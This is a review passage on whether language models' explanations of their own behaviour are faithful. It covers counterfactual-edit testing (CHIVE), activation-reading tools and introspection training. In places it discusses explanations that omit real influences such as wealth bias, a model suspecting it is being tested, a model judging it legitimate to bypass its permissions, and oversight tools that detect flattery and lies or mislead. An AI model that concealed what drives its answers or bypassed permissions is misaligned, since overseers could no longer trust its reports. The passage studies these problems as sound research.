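Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) automated the whole conversion in *Walk the Talk?*. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes versions of the question with one concept removed or changed. The researchers run the model under study 50 times on each version and measure how much its answers shift. GPT-4o then marks which concepts each of the model's explanations presents as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between each concept's measured effect and how often the explanations cite it.

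One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o, also one of the models under study, nearly always answered that this was undetermined.

| Concept | Measured effect on GPT-4o | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
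| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between these columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model pools information across questions. Without the wealth information, GPT-4o often picked the man who asked for help. In its explanations, it cited the ambiguity of the question and never mentioned that the men's wealth had made it more cautious.

This is useful evidence about ordinary sentences, and it covers every concept on the list rather than only a planted cue. But how often explanations mention a concept doesn't measure how much influence they attribute to it. The measure of effect also has no direction, so an explanation that said wealth had made the model more likely to choose would count as a correct mention even if the effect was the opposite.

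The conversion makes mistakes too. In a question about two people who might have been buying drugs, GPT-4o listed "genders" and "social identities (race and gender)" as separate concepts. In a medical question, removing the statement that a patient was anorexic had almost no effect on the answers, probably because the text still said that she refused meals and thought herself fat. Explanations that cited her anorexia therefore looked unfaithful when they may have been right. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Just 30 of the questions about social bias required 14,900 responses from each model.

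The fourth explanation in the earlier table is the only one that CEBaB can't score, because no judge can convert a sentence about "but" into an effect of food, service, ambiance or noise. Yet it is the best of the four if the classifier really is reacting to the conjunction. Scoring it would require an experiment designed around its claim, closer to the prompt edits in *Would this change your answer?*

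## CHIVE: testing explanations of unplanned behaviour by experiment

An explanation that blames one word in a prompt is easy to test if a researcher can change the word and run the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), by Adam Karvonen of the Anthropic Fellows Program and three Anthropic researchers, automates such tests for behaviour that nobody planned. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), needs no planted cue and no fixed list of concepts. It has four steps:

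1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. The target model gives 30 new answers after each edit, and another language model applies the same yes/no question to every answer.
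4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's conclusion.

In the main runs, the judge is also Opus 4.6, so it may miss the same errors as the investigator. That could affect which conclusions the judge accepts, but not the measured rates.

### A function with misleading names

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing a short function, randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than its first argument, then adds its second argument. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does.

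The other edits show how the investigator narrowed down the cause.

| Edit | Answers with the error | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% | −80 |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% | −70 |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | −43 |
| Add a comment on what the parameters really do | 73% | −13 |
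| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |

Gemma seems to make the mistake mainly when both names suggest the ends of a range. Renaming both parameters is a valid counterfactual but not a minimal one, since renaming "min" alone prevents nearly all the errors.

The investigator also rejects the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug in order to seem helpful. The evidence for this rejection is weaker, because asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate.

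### From edits to true and false claims

Karvonen and colleagues build a test by writing claims about up to four edits from each investigation. Each claim states that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. In the randomNum case, renaming the parameters "a" and "b" could give a true claim and adding the comment could give a false one, but asking Gemma to look for bugs could not give either.

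Excluding cases where the rate changed by an intermediate amount makes the labels more reliable. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so if there were a single cut-off, many labels near it would depend on chance. The false claims are also reasonably hard to spot, because each comes from a hypothesis that the investigator thought worth testing.

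LLM judges then keep only the claims whose cause is concrete, whose effect recurs when an agent makes the edit again from its description, and whose edit changes only one thing. Gemma's 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing the numbers of true and false claims. Because of these filters, the test favours behaviour with a single, concrete cause, although the main results were the same without them.

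An investigation cost about $1.90 for test data and $0.90 for training data, excluding the cost of running the target model. One run on 4,714 prompts cost about $3,300, or roughly $2.50 for each of Gemma's remaining claims. CounterEval's opinion ratings would have cost far more per item than CHIVE's labels, which record what the model did.

### The explanations go unscored

Each investigation also produces a written explanation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes, so they take all the labels from the experiments and don't treat the explanations as ground truth. CHIVE can therefore show that an edit changed the behaviour, but not that the explanation describes the cause clearly, completely or even correctly.

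The randomNum case illustrates the gap. According to the full report, Gemma traced each step of the arithmetic correctly, then contradicted itself when it summarized the range. A shorter explanation in the paper says that Gemma relied on the names "rather than tracing the arithmetic". These accounts conflict, but the renaming experiment is consistent with both. Reading Gemma's answers could show which account is right, but the claim's label would be the same either way.

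The researchers tried using an LLM judge to grade explanations but found it unreliable. Explanations often named something close to the edited feature without matching it, and long explanations with many guesses were more likely to include the right one. The researchers then kept only cases with a single unambiguous trigger, such as one phrase, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Models trained on CHIVE's explanations did better on this measure, but the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test, so the researchers regard the result as preliminary.

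### Tools that read activations

CHIVE's claims can also test tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** (NLA) describes an activation in free text.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

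A predictor, such as Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. When given a tool, it could first query the target model's activations up to five times. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The table gives the results for claims about Gemma.

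| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target model, when the researchers allowed more queries, and when they had Claude Fable 5 optimize the instructions for each tool overnight. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

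The NLA's text usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but an LLM judge found statements that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 claims whose edit had changed the behaviour (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of those whose edit had little effect, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

The NLA's text was sometimes misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers tend to set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the NLA's text was about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor concluded that the setting didn't matter and lowered its estimate from 56% to 32%.

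Activations may still contain useful information despite these results. The tools could only read them, because a predictor that could alter the prompt or the activations could run something close to the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do under this restriction.

### Training models on the experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's data to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. In one version, a model saw one of its own answers and a claim about it, and had to say whether the claim was true. After this training, both models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC on new investigations, including some based on simulated safety tests instead of real user prompts. They also became much better at judging whether removing a planted cue would change their answer, although the training had not targeted planted cues.

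However, a good AUROC doesn't guarantee useful yes-or-no answers. When a user's opinion had swayed the larger model's verdict on a moral question, the trained model recognized this only 11% of the time. It had learned to rank the cases better, but still answered "no" to nearly all of them.

Training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. The larger model's accuracy in identifying whether a cue had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. After training, the smaller model's explanations cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where that opinion had influenced the model and 82% of cases where it hadn't. The trained models' explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. On new investigations, they helped weaker readers predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones.

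### Why self-explanations helped in one study and not in another

Without this training, the models' explanations of their own behaviour didn't help readers at all. This appears to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding, measured by Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), that self-explanations from all 18 of their models helped predictors.

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
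|---|---|---|
| What the model explains | Yes/no decisions, mostly about people described by a few features | Unexpected behaviour on open-ended prompts |
| What changes | At most two features in most datasets | Whatever the investigator chose to edit |
| Readers | Five small or mid-sized models | Five models, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8 |
| What readers see without the explanation | Both questions and the first answer | The transcript, the behaviour and the edit |
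| Effect of untrained self-explanations | NSG of 11% to 37% | No benefit |

The difference in task is the most likely reason. A model that predicts heart disease from eight or so features can mention most of them, and one of these will often be the feature that changes. A model explaining why it turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline would have to pick out the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" from the user's prompt. CHIVE also selects behaviour that surprised a capable language model, which models may be especially bad at explaining. Mayne and colleagues' results fit this account, since the gains were much smaller on their one set of ordinary written questions.

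In one of CHIVE's examples, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. Its reasoning was plausible but left out the most important cause, the show's position in the list.

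The choice of readers probably matters less. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations helped the stronger predictors less, but in CHIVE even the weak readers gained nothing from untrained models' explanations. A lack of room for improvement is also a poor account of the difference, because Opus 4.8 judged about 74% of Gemma's claims correctly from the transcript alone, close to the accuracy of Mayne and colleagues' predictors without explanations.

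The baselines also differ, because a CHIVE transcript includes the model's full response, which may already reveal some of its reasons. Part of the gain in the other study also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict that the answer would change. That correction raises NSG, which is based on accuracy, but not AUROC, CHIVE's main score, which depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims. Hong and Roth likewise found that explanations corrected a general tendency, in their case to repeat the model's original answer.

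### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

The 2026 studies also disagree about whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. For both targets, the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the target did. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had also reported an advantage on three tasks, even over more capable models.

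According to Karvonen and colleagues, that earlier work included the same pair of models in a test with planted cues. They suggest the advantage may be fragile and may appear only after a model has learned the general patterns in the target's behaviour, which takes more data when the behaviour is varied.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how removing a cue would change their answers, using labels based on each model's behaviour before training. Training altered the behaviour slightly, so some labels went out of date. In these cases, the main model's predictions matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks, which is good evidence that it wasn't just repeating its training data. But the effect disappeared when the training did nothing to keep the model's behaviour close to the original. The questions also pointed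 out the cue, so the models only had to predict its effect.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reports the largest advantage. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role, trained to answer questions about what the model had done or would do. Some of the training data came from CHIVE's method. The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907 at detecting problems such as flattery and lies, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two other models trained on the same data.

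Self-knowledge can't easily explain all of this gap. An outside model with no such training scored 0.828 by reading only the transcripts, so the two comparison models may have learned poorly from the data. The test also differs from CHIVE's in that most of its questions are about whether a behaviour occurred, not which edit would prevent it. The researchers did not evaluate the accuracy of the observer's free-form answers.

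Even a real advantage need not involve introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that, in studies where models describe activations, a model naturally works with its own internal representations, while another model must first learn to translate them. This is a fair objection to psychological interpretations, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the explanation is right.

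### Identifying a state without explaining it

The way NLAs learn may explain why the NLA's text contains almost no causal statements. One model turns an activation into text, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text, and a closer reconstruction earns a higher reward. Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that this rewards a text for identifying an activation, whether or not it correctly describes what the activation does.

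They imagine a description with two parts: a list of words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and a statement of its purpose, to break bad news gently. If the list is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the purpose would not lower the score. Replacing the purpose with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

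Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have had this effect.

The argument shows that a good reconstruction doesn't establish that a description is true, but it doesn't show that descriptions are usually false. Šekrst and Geld worry about unchecked causal statements, whereas in CHIVE the NLA produced hardly any causal statements. Both problems could arise because the training doesn't directly reward true statements about causes.

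Better NLAs have not clearly solved this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave an NLA more information from inside the model and briefly rewarded it for accurate claims. Most scores improved, but the score for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer did not. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes NLA texts more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details, so a text can help with predictions and still contain false statements.

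### When there is no clean experiment

CHIVE relies on researchers being able to edit the prompt and see what happens, but anyone who can do that has little need for an explanation to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their test as a checkable stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model behaves well only because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Researchers could check this by making the scenario more realistic, but it is hard to create a convincing situation in which a model has the opportunity to kill someone.

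Anthropic uses activation-reading tools for such questions. The online summary of *Would this change your answer?* gives the example of a finding that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. This finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it considered this illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. The researchers therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence.

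In a forum post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of them calls CHIVE a fair test that lowered their opinion of the tools, but notes that it doesn't cover the cases where they expected the tools to help most. This defence is reasonable, because a tool might detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested and still be poor at finding which word in a prompt caused an error. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B guessed facts about a text's author, such as their native language, more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. But detecting what a model represents doesn't show that a tool can identify causes.

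Another defence is that the tools suggest ideas for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, and in every case the models named the same cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. These cases therefore don't show that the NLA found causes a language model couldn't have guessed, though it might still save time or draw attention to unnoticed behaviour.

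Šekrst and Geld propose testing a sample of the NLA's causal statements by altering the activation, and marking the rest as hypotheses. This would be a clear improvement but would not always settle what the activation means. Suppose that suppressing an activation makes a model behave worse, and the NLA describes it as the belief that the model is being tested. The experiment would show that the activation affects the behaviour, but not that the description is right, because an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts could have the same effect.
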